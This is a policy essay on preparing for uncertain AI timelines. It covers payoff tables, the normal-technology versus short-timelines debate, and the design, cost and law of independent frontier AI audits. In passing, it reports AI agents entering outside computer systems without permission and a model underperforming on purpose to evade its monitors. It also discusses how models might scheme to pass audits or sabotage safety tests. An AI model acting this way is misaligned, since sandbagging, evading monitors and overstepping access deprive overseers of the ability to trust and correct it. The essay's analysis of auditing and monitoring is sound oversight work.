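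Narayanan and Kapoor describe all of these except the last as "no regret" policies that would help whatever AI turns out to be, and independent audits might belong with them. They admit that spreading AI widely could make a superintelligent system harder to control, but they would still do it cautiously while improving governments' ability to change course. That seems the weakest part of the plan, because nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have copied, whereas a government can close a competition office or merge two regulators. Publishing the most capable models doesn't qualify as a "no regret" policy by their own test, which is that a policy should do no harm if the assumptions are wrong.

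They are much more critical of what they call nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit how many organisations can get powerful AI. These include export controls, licences for building models and bans on open models. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and that training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. Even if nonproliferation succeeded, more products would share the same flaws, like those that let computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, and only the staff of a few companies would have the access that serious safety research needs.

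If AI is a normal technology, drastic restrictions do harm. The payoff table can include this claim by lowering the payoff of emergency measures under late arrival from 2 to −4. Expandable measures then have the higher expected value until the chance of early arrival reaches 83%, instead of 67%. Someone who puts the chance at 75% would therefore switch from emergency to expandable measures. Neither minister's choice changes, since neither preferred emergency measures to begin with.

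Ord disputes the claim that restrictions can't work. He told 80,000 Hours that ASML may be the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to produce advanced chips, so limiting its sales might slow the growth in computing power. He also points to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union cut bombers in half on the runway so the other side's spy planes could see them. He thinks people who say nobody could verify an AI treaty have often spent less than a day thinking about it. But he accepts that a ban on going beyond some level could leave many developers just below it, ready to race. Controls on chipmaking equipment also don't affect chips that companies already own or models that are already public, so his answer works better for future training than for misuse of existing systems.

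The other reply is that rapid progress could weaken resilience, which depends partly on learning from small disasters before large ones, as people did with cars and guns. In Wiblin's interview, Ord says that a jump equal to five years of progress in one year could skip the smaller failures that would normally lead to regulation. In the payoff table, this would lower the early payoff of expandable measures, which need time to grow, from 6 to perhaps 2. Another measure would then have a higher expected value whatever the odds. A planner using minimax regret would still choose expandable measures, because their largest regret would be 6, compared with 7 for the others. This supports Ord's warning more clearly than his own example of the book does.

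Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a sudden advance in a laboratory doesn't immediately cause an equally sudden change in the world, since people still have to deploy the technology. The incidents of 2026 weaken that answer, because agents that developers were still testing entered outside systems. Resilience is still worth having in a fast scenario, since backups and repaired software help against any attacker, but relying on it to improve in time is doubtful.

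### Acting now or waiting to learn

Economists have studied the same problem by asking how quickly a society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be dangerous. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that raises productivity in many industries but could do great damage, while people learn over time how serious the danger is. They find that society should adopt the technology gradually, and usually speed up later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies that don't bear the whole cost of the damage will adopt it too fast.

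The result depends on how people learn about harms. *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that if people discover harms mainly by using AI, delay also delays the discovery, and faster adoption can be better. The case for faster adoption is stronger when users can easily stop using the technology. Both models seem right, but about different risks. A hospital can try an AI scheduling tool, find its faults and switch it off, but a lasting loss of control could not be reversed once people discovered it.

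The economists are discussing when to adopt AI, but a government also has to decide when to adopt safety measures. Delaying AI adoption gives it time to prepare, which it would use up by delaying the safety measures too. The payoff table shows how much a year of learning could be worth. Suppose the ministers could wait a year and then know for certain whether AI will arrive early. At a 20% chance of early arrival, they would expect 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.8 points, compared with 7.4 for choosing institution-building today. The information is therefore worth up to 1.4 points, provided the delay itself doesn't lower the payoffs.

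But suppose the delay halves what both emergency and expandable measures can achieve if AI arrives early, and reduces what institution-building can achieve by a tenth. The expected result of waiting then falls to 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 8.1 = 7.3, slightly worse than acting now. Certainty after a year is also far more than anyone can expect, given Ord's view that the uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI is very close.

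Research doesn't require the government to wait, however. If it caused no delay, perfect information would be worth about 1.1 points to the minister who says 15% and about 2.6 to the one who says 45%. The two want different measures, but both should be willing to pay for evidence. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself. They complain that researchers know remarkably little about how criminals and other attackers use AI. The AI Incident Database collects failures from news reports, so it misses those that journalists never hear about or don't find interesting enough to report. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund better research, monitor how people use AI, tell researchers what kind of evidence would change a policy, and support joint projects between people with opposing views.

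The evidence a policy produces would also count as one of its benefits. An incident-reporting rule might prevent few accidents in its first year but show which kinds are becoming common. The weakness of this approach is that evidence about current models may be a poor guide to later ones. Ministers could measure chatbot fraud accurately for years and learn nothing about whether recursive self-improvement will work.

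### Dividing effort between early and late arrival

A government doesn't have to choose a single measure, and neither does a charity or a research field. When people divide money or working hours between early and late arrival, they need to consider how likely each is and how much good an extra hour or pound would do if it happened. The second quantity is called leverage, and the two multiply:

weight of a possibility = its probability × leverage if it happens

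Suppose early arrival has a probability of 20% and an hour spent preparing for it would do three times as much good as an hour spent on late arrival. Multiplying probability by benefit gives early arrival a weight of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and late arrival a weight of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If every extra hour were as useful as the last, all the effort should go to late arrival because its weight is larger. In practice, the best opportunities run out. If each doubling of effort on a possibility adds the same benefit, effort is best divided in proportion to the weights, with 43% going to early arrival and 57% to late. If the chance of early arrival were 50%, its share would rise to 75%.

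Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) challenges the common assumption that early arrival has more leverage. The usual reasons for the assumption are that few people are working on the problem and that a takeover by AI seems more likely if there is little time to prepare. But the movement that funds much of the work has grown by 10–25% a year, so its resources could be two to six times larger after another eight years. People would also understand the problem better by then. And preventing a takeover is worth more if the world that survives it is likely to go well.

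The note's two authors each estimated that last factor for three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. They multiplied the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good values in charge, and avoiding later failures of judgement or cooperation. The result is roughly the chance of a nearly ideal future if AI doesn't take over.

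| AI research fully automated by the end of | First author's estimate | Second author's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both put the highest value on 2035. They give more weight to the risk of a sudden seizure of power if AI comes in 2027, and to the influence of authoritarian governments, especially China's, if it comes in 2045. Lowering the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

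They conclude that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably have the most leverage if AI arrives within a few years. Donors have more leverage if it arrives nearer to 2035, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars quickly. For work on making the future better, rather than preventing a takeover, they tentatively favour planning for AI that arrives in more than ten years.

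Forethought openly says that these numbers are too rough to rely on heavily. It calls some of them "illegible guesses" and writes that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 on top. The authors' estimates for 2027 differ almost fivefold, so they agree only on the ratios. The arithmetic also seems to contain an error, since the first author's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16 instead of 0.14, which would cut that author's advantage for 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%. More importantly, the method counts almost nothing except the chance of a nearly ideal future, so these estimates of leverage are of little use to a minister who wants to protect hospitals from cyberattacks, although the concept itself is useful.

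The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks most people should still concentrate on short timelines. In a comment that Wiblin read to Ord in the 80,000 Hours interview, Greenblatt gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He argued that it is easier to make concrete plans for a world that resembles today's, and that most work aimed at early arrival would remain useful if AI came later. Ord agreed with nearly all of this but did not think the conclusion applied to everyone. He thought that someone with an even chance of reaching a senior government post on AI by 2035, or a scientist with a credible plan for a new approach to making AI safe, should probably keep going.

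Part of their disagreement is about probability. Ord's estimate of one in five is well below Greenblatt's one in two, though Ord's is for a more demanding event. The rest is about who should do what. Ord compares the situation to a race that could be a sprint or a marathon, and he wants people suited to each to keep doing what they do well. He also wants a few people to watch the overall balance and direct newcomers with equally good options to whichever side is short of help. He told the interviewer that governments and most other institutions neglect early arrival, while some of his own colleagues give it too much attention. In his essay for Forethought, he recommends that governments give early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone justifies, because they would be least prepared for it.

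He extends his volcano example to show how a government might do this. If the eruption comes within a year, there is no time to build lava barriers, so the town needs an evacuation plan. If it comes in ten years, barriers could save the town, but only if work on them begins long before. The mayor should therefore pay for both the evacuation plan and the barriers.

Whether such a mixture beats a single flexible measure depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose the ministers split their budget evenly between the emergency measures and institution-building in the payoff table. If half the money buys half the payoff, the split scores 4.5 for early arrival and 5.5 for late, and expandable measures are better in both cases. If half the money buys 70% of the payoff, the split scores 6.3 and 7.7, which beats expandable measures in both cases. The second assumption is often realistic, since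 the first ten inspectors usually take on the most important cases.

Specialists can also undermine each other's work. A ministry that encourages companies to publish their most capable models will undo the work of another that restricts access to them, whereas an evacuation plan doesn't weaken a barrier. Narayanan and Kapoor expect compromise between the two worldviews to fail because their measures can conflict in this way. A shared portfolio can include measures for very different futures, but someone has to check that they don't undermine each other.

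## Whether auditing is worth doing on either view

Independent auditing of AI developers is a natural candidate for a shared portfolio, because it seems useful whether transformative AI arrives early or late. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank, to make such audits effective and universal. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, argues that companies shouldn't "check their own homework" on safety, whether AI is a normal technology or an unusually dangerous one. His argument has three premises:

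1. People rightly expect independent checks on ordinary technologies that can do serious harm.
2. Frontier AI can do serious harm even if it is an ordinary technology.
3. If AI is more dangerous than an ordinary technology, it needs independent checks even more.

On either view, therefore, the companies building the most capable AI need independent checks. Two ministers with very different forecasts could accept this without first agreeing on when transformative AI will arrive.

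*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives better safety as one of two main motives for auditing. People inside a company may judge a system safe too early, because they can fall into groupthink and want to release products on time. In tests before release, AISI and its American counterpart have already found problems that developers then fixed.

The other motive for auditing is to let organizations deploy AI with confidence. A hospital can't examine a language model's training itself, but a credible audit would give it an expert assessment to rely on, help it show a court that it had taken reasonable care, and give its insurer some basis for setting a price. Careful developers would gain too, because a careless competitor can now make the same safety claims at lower cost. This motive fits the normal-technology view, in which doubts about reliability hold back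 adoption. The safety motive matters more on the short-timelines view.

Both groups that wrote the joint essay in Asterisk support auditing. Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland, Narayanan and Kapoor all want independent auditors to evaluate AI systems regularly, both during training and at the end of it, and want developers to be required to disclose their safety measures. They don't say who should pay the auditors or how much the auditors should see. Their proposal also covers only the safety of AI systems, whereas Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions. The five disagree sharply about the 2030s, so their agreement on auditing is striking, though it doesn't show that audits work.

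### Whether the premises hold

The first premise is true of many technologies, though it often became true only after a disaster. The United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale after a drug called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation standards rose sharply after accidents such as the Grand Canyon crash of 1956. A sceptic could conclude that the normal approach is to wait for harm and then design checks to match it.

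Industry has also sometimes wanted checks early. Brundage and colleagues mention the American aviation law of 1926, which industry leaders championed because they thought aeroplanes would never reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. Companies also choose to pay Underwriters Laboratories to test and certify their consumer products because buyers want certification. Nor can the sceptic say, after the incidents of 2026, that there has been no warning about AI.

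Brundage also asked several AI systems to score how much outside scrutiny different technologies receive. AI scored far below technologies that could kill fewer people in a single incident. He rightly tells readers not to take the details too seriously, because the scores are the AI systems' own estimates.

We can also infer little from the premise about the quality of audits. The auditors of Enron and Wirecard failed to prevent two of the largest corporate scandals of recent decades, and regulators let Boeing do too much of the safety certification of its own 737 MAX. These cases support having good independent checks, but they also show that a bad check can go unnoticed for years.

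Few people on either side would dispute the second premise now that agents from four developers have entered real computer systems without permission.

The third premise is the weakest, because audits can become more necessary without becoming more effective. As AI becomes more dangerous, an audit could prevent more harm but may be less likely to prevent any. An auditor who tests a simple chatbot for bad medical advice can assume that it isn't trying to pass, but a more capable model might recognise the test and behave well until it is over. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AI systems were at least a few months from being able to undermine an audit through sophisticated scheming. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra, when told to evade its monitors, underperformed on purpose without being detected. The premise therefore holds only if audits become more thorough as AI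 becomes more capable.

### What an audit has to achieve

Suppose that auditing a developer costs $10 million a year and that a serious failure there would cost society $5 billion. Both figures are assumptions. The audit pays for itself on average if

cut in the yearly chance of failure > $10 million / $5 billion = 0.2 percentage points

An audit prevents a failure only if it finds the problem and someone then fixes it, so

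cut = yearly chance of failure × share of problems the audit finds × share of those the company fixes as a result

If the auditors find half of the problems that would lead to a failure, and the company fixes half of those because of the audit, the audit removes a quarter of the risk. It is then worth its cost if the yearly chance of failure without it is above 0.8%. The table shows how this threshold changes with the size of the loss and the quality of the audit.

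| Loss from a failure | Cut needed, in percentage points | Yearly chance of failure needed if the audit removes 25% of the risk | Yearly chance needed if it removes 1% of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 | 4% | 100% |
| $5 billion | 0.2 | 0.8% | 20% |
| $500 billion | 0.002 | 0.008% | 0.2% |

Someone who holds the normal-technology view might use the second row, where auditing is worth the expense only if auditors are reasonably good at finding ordinary failures. The last row is closer to the short-timelines view, on which the losses could be enormous but auditors might miss nearly everything that mattered. Even an audit that removed only 1% of the risk would be worth $10 million if the yearly chance of such a loss were above 0.2%.

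The example leaves out the cost of delay. If the audit held up a useful product and cost its users another $40 million, it would have to cut the probability of a $5 billion loss by 1 percentage point, rather than 0.2, to break even. The example also compares auditing only with doing nothing. A government with $10 million might prevent more harm by repairing hospital software, so auditing may not be the first thing to fund even if it is worth doing on either view.

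### How deep an audit goes

Brundage's argument doesn't specify what kind of audit to buy. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. A high level doesn't mean a company is safe, since an auditor could be highly confident that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | What auditors do | What they can find | What they can miss | Rough cost |
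|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Test one system, usually for a few weeks, and read selected internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring safety failures | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Spend months testing important systems, interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's own tests | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas they examine | Problems elsewhere; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
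| 3: high | Monitor the company for years, with full access to its models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Verify continuously, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

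The costs are rough estimates, and all are below the $10 million in the example. A $1 million audit breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of a $5 billion loss by only 0.02 percentage points.

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditors take on trust. At level 1, the auditors largely accept what the company tells them. They might report that they tested a system for three weeks and found no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, they also check that the model they tested is the one customers use, and that managers followed the company's own rules when releasing it.

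Level 3 auditors try to rule out systems that the company hasn't mentioned. One method is compute accounting, which compares a company's computing power with the work it reports. If a company has 100,000 chips and can account for what 97,000 of them were doing, any hidden training run can have used at most 3,000. Level 4 auditors assume that the company may be actively cheating. Their methods draw on arms control, and could one day let the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

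Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers, meaning those no more than about a year behind the best, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. They considered level 1 already possible and expected level 2 to become possible by mid-2026. Level 3 looked very difficult to them and level 4 infeasible, but they thought that with large investments level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year.

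Each view suggests an audit level, though neither has an official one. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about careless companies that cut corners to keep up with competitors. A level 2 audit would find much of this corner-cutting, and on their view society would have time to recover from what the audit missed. Level 2 is therefore probably enough for the leading developers.

On the short-timelines view, audits should be at level 3 or above, at least for a company that is automating its own research. A level 2 audit could miss the most dangerous system, which might be one that the company uses internally and has told nobody about, or one that hides its aims from both the company and the auditors. If governments agreed to slow down, they would need level 4 audits to detect cheating.

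The people who most need levels 3 and 4 therefore expect to have the least time to develop them. On the AI Futures estimates from November, AI could well match top experts before 2028, and level 4 might not exist by then even on the hopeful schedule. Someone who takes that forecast seriously should start with methods that need no new technology. Auditors can work inside the company, which can vet them thoroughly and divide its most sensitive secrets among them. Governments can reward employees who reveal hidden systems. These methods would be hard to extend to many companies, but auditors and governments can start using them before anyone has perfected hardware checks.

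### Why findings expire

Audit findings start to go out of date as soon as the developer changes something. A company can give a model a new tool, loosen a filter or send some users to a different version, and any of these changes can make the product more dangerous. Capability also grows between audits, perhaps eightfold in a year.

Brundage and colleagues propose more frequent checks for whatever changes faster. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture and the rules for releasing models, once or twice a year. A new training run, release or serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automated monitoring would track the parts that change fastest, such as the settings of the live product.

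Each certificate would also list the conditions under which it holds. For example, auditors might certify a model on the assumption that it has no internet access. If the company turned on web browsing, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until the auditors had reviewed the change. Aviation and information security already have similar rules, but AI companies change their products far more often, and nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new review. If the trigger is too sensitive, auditors will spend their time on trivial updates.

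More frequent checks don't help if the tests are obsolete. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

The timing of a check also matters. Outside evaluators used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research points out that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo argues for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Apollo does this work itself and would benefit from more of it, but its point about timing is correct and supports the joint essay's call for audits during training.

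### Who pays, and who can afford it

Auditors have a reason to please whoever hires them. Brundage and colleagues blame failures such as Enron partly on auditors who earned most of their money from a few large clients. The same problem could easily arise in AI, because there are so few leading developers. Financial auditors often consider their independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of their firm's annual fees. An AI auditor paid equally by five developers, with no other clients, would get 20% from each.

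Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on both of the state's new auditing laws, raises the same concern in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), warning that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess.

Insurers could pay for audits instead of the companies being audited, since they have a financial interest in accurate findings. Or a regulator could choose the auditors and pay them from a levy on the industry. A levy of 0.1% on OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue would raise about $100 million a year, enough for ten audits at $10 million each. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on such alternatives by the end of 2026 but didn't recommend a particular one, because there is little evidence about which works best.

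An auditor funded by a levy would still need the company's cooperation to see its next model, and may soften a report to keep that cooperation. Legal rights of access would reduce this pressure more than a new source of money would.

For small companies, the problem is cost. A $1 million audit is trivial for a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, but it would take 5% of the revenue of one with $20 million. A start-up might decide not to release a product because of that cost. This would trouble Narayanan and Kapoor in particular, because their plan for resilience relies on competition.

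Lawmakers can limit the damage by auditing only the largest developers. The Illinois law does this, but it also defines a frontier model by a fixed amount of training computation, 10^26 operations. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models exceed this threshold now, while analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold that isn't updated will gradually cover models that are no longer near the frontier. But exempting every small company would be a mistake on the short-timelines view, because a small laboratory might build something very dangerous before it had any customers.

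### Weak standards and false reassurance

An auditor has to judge a company against some standard, and the existing standards are weak. Brundage and colleagues note that most regulations require only that developers have some kind of safety policy, so a company could write a vague policy, follow it perfectly and pass a thorough audit. If the standard were more precise, companies might learn to pass the audit without becoming safer.

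Their solution is to keep the goals general and let auditors change the methods. They also propose an oversight body modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron. The new body would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. This is sensible, but it needs legislation. Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 in favour of standards for independent evaluators.

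Even an accurate audit can mislead. A developer might have a carefully protected public chatbot and a more powerful internal model with few restrictions. If an auditor examined only the chatbot and correctly reported that its safeguards worked, readers could wrongly conclude that the company was safe. A combination of safe parts can also be unsafe. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single conversation may still do harm when a company connects it to tools and lets it work for hours.

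False reassurance can make an audit worse than useless. In the $5 billion example, if a favourable report makes customers less careful and so raises the yearly chance of a failure by 0.1 percentage points, the audit has to prevent 0.3 points of risk, instead of 0.2, to be worth its cost.

Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its assurance level, its exclusions and its assumptions. That would help regulators and insurers more than the public. People have long believed that a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, although auditors promise much less. An AI company could easily advertise a level 1 audit as proof of safety.

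### Harm that starts outside the developer

On the normal-technology view, much of the danger depends on how people use AI. A hospital may rely on a model for a task the model does badly, and no audit of the developer would reveal that. Brundage's comparison with electricity raises the same problem. His example is the industry that helped manufacturers make safe electrical products, and those products are closer to the hospital's software than to the underlying model.

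Brundage and colleagues reply that a single model underlies thousands of products, so a fix by the developer improves all of them. Nobody can fully trust an audit of the hospital's software if the model inside it hasn't been examined. They also want separate checks on high-risk uses. The 2026 incidents strengthen their case because they happened before any customer was involved.

Auditing still misses a lot that matters on the normal-technology view. The proposal focuses on models that developers keep private, since anyone can alter a published model after the audit. It also isn't meant to cover broad changes to society, such as economic upheaval or people losing skills because they depend on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, who worry most about such gradual harms, can support auditing and still think it doesn't address the larger problem.

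### What follows a failed audit

An audit prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. Under the proposal, a developer could fix problems before the auditors published their report, and if it refused access without good reason, the auditors would assume the worst. The oversight body could punish a bad auditor, but the proposal leaves open what should happen to a developer that fails an audit and continues anyway.

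Customers such as hospitals might cancel their contracts with developers that don't pass an audit, and insurers might refuse to cover them. Governments could also buy AI for health and defence only from developers that have passed. On the normal-technology view, this pressure may well be enough when backed by regulators who deal with the companies that ignore it.

Auditing alone would not be enough on the short-timelines view. A company that uses its best model only for its own research has no customers for that model who might leave over a bad audit. If auditors found that the model was sabotaging safety tests, someone would need the power to stop the company from using it, and would have to act within days. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings don't influence a developer's decisions.

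### What laws require and developers have promised

On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the first American law to require audits of large frontier developers. OpenAI endorsed the law. From 2028, an independent third party must audit these developers every year. According to Mondaq, the law covers any large frontier developer whose models people in Illinois can use, which in practice includes every major one.

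California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September. AB 1405 requires people who audit compliance with the state's AI laws to register from January 2029. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the same matters at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Their reports must include measures to correct problems. SB 813 creates a voluntary category of auditors with government credentials. Developers have a reason to hire one because an audit can reduce their legal liability.

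Nine days later, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. He also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the companies developing the most powerful AI, and whether it should define an adequate audit.

At the national level, the only commitment is voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits each company to four layers of control. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists them as internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that makes sure the company fixes any problems.

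The accord creates no new legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards together. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a passage saying that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later. Until then, each company can choose an easy audit and truthfully say it has kept its promise.

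In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match him. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company laptops, office space and internal tools. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how the models are built.

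Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it has defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November report, which showed how much this power can limit what METR publishes. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, needs the company's approval to publish.

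The arrangement is probably between levels 2 and 3. METR has months of access and can interview staff, but level 3 auditors could examine everything, including the models' design. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the design partly because evaluators may also work for its competitors.

Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams with decades of established procedure. He thinks six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and will inevitably leave some things unreviewed, though he still prefers six to none. Bank examiners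 also answer to a regulator, while METR works at Anthropic by agreement with the company.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that OpenAI would be able to detect such behaviour. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's two reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

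Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these terms do not fulfil Altman's pledge, because each evaluator gets only the access that OpenAI thinks its task requires. He still considers the four organisations good choices and welcomes the pilot. Apollo's plan at least addresses the dangers that worry people with short timelines, since it covers models in training and internal use.

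### Whether there are enough auditors

Laws have been much slower to take effect than voluntary pledges. Anthropic announced METR's new access five weeks after Amodei's commitment, helped by a year of earlier work together, whereas the Illinois audit requirement does not start until 2028. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, only the voluntary arrangements will be in place, and a company can withdraw from those when they become inconvenient. If it arrives in the 2030s, legislators will have had several years to improve the laws.

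Both depend on a very small profession. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluation of frontier AI. They put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20. On those figures, the six-person Apollo team at OpenAI would be about a third of Apollo's staff. If legislators suddenly required deep audits of every developer, companies would have to wait for auditors or accept poor ones.

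The proposal is to combine small specialist groups with large accounting and security firms, and to train academic researchers who already have many of the technical skills. Governments can pay for that training now without choosing between the two views. The training would add auditors before the Illinois requirement takes effect, and the same people could work on level 3 methods if AI advances faster than lawmakers expect.

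## Which observations should change the plan

A government can start training auditors without choosing between the two views, but it will eventually have to decide whether to train many more or spend the money elsewhere. Signposts help because ministers agree in advance on what they would need to see. A good signpost meets three conditions:

- the short-timelines and normal-technology views predict different values for it;
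- someone can measure it early enough for a response to work;
- a particular action follows when it reaches a stated level.

High benchmark scores fail the first condition because they would give neither group a reason to change its mind. In the joint essay for Asterisk, both groups expected AI to match human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, perhaps even on tests with AGI in their names, such as ARC-AGI.

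Benchmark scores provide a little evidence about AI timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast faster progress on FrontierMath. But someone can also have a long timeline because they distrust benchmarks, and high scores won't change that person's forecast.

Lists of things AI can't do also often fail to distinguish a sceptic's forecast from that of someone who expects faster progress. *My AI predictions for 2027*, written by a sceptic, predicted that at the end of that year AI would still not produce great business ideas or, except by accident, important scientific breakthroughs. One of the *AI 2027* authors replied that most of the list seemed right as a median forecast. The *AI 2027* scenario was faster than about 80% of the outcomes that author thought possible.

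### How the joint predictions have fared

The two groups made several other predictions together in November 2025, and some have aged better than others.

| What both groups expected | Period | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI could outscore experts on the main benchmarks of 2025 | By 2027 or 2028 | On course |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive | Before 2029 | It has not arrived, but one group has largely abandoned the prediction |
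| AI may still fail at errands such as booking a flight | To the end of 2029 | AI still makes basic mistakes in comparable work |
| AI will not discover new science independently | To early 2029 | Disputable after recent proofs in mathematics |
| Automating parts of AI research will speed it up, but not dramatically | Until strong AGI | Doubtful at Anthropic |
| AI will remain misaligned in ways that tests often miss | On current trends | The incidents of 2026 fit |

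The prediction about strong AGI has become more useful to track because the groups no longer agree on it. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland originally agreed with it "only barely". By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought AI might well match top experts before 2028. The two views can therefore be tested at the end of 2028, but that is far too late to start preparing in case the faster one is right.

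Whether the prediction about science holds may depend on the word "independently". Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If the proof stands, the groups can still say that AI didn't make the discovery independently, but few people reading their essay in 2025 would have expected them to need that defence.

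"Dramatically" is just as vague. Mowshowitz reports that Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the speed-up at Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in the company's safety rules. A signpost needs a number so that people don't have to argue later about whether a change counts as "dramatic".

### How much to learn from nothing happening

In the pooling example, a planner gave equal weight to a fast model with a 55% chance of transformative AI within five years and a slow model with a 5% chance. If five years pass without it, the planner has seen an outcome to which the fast model gave 45% and the slow model 95%. By Bayes' rule,

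new weight on the slow model = (0.5 × 95%) / (0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 45%) ≈ 68%

The planner should now think the slow model is about twice as likely to be right as the fast one, but this doesn't justify dismantling the preparations. In the same example, the pooled chance of arrival in the following five years would still be about 19%, down from 30% for the first five.

One uneventful year should change much less. If the chance of arrival that year was 15% under the fast model and 1% under the slow model, the slow model's weight would rise from 50% to only 54%. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about GPT-5 in their AI as Normal Technology guide.

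A planner can learn faster from a well-chosen signpost than from waiting for transformative AI itself. For example, an observation might have a 60% chance of appearing within a year if the fast model is right and a 10% chance if the slow model is right. If it appears, the fast model's weight rises from 50% to 86%. If it doesn't, the slow model's weight rises from 50% to 69%, about the same shift as from five years without transformative AI. High benchmark scores might have a 90% chance under both models, in which case seeing them would leave the weights at 50%.

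### Better candidates

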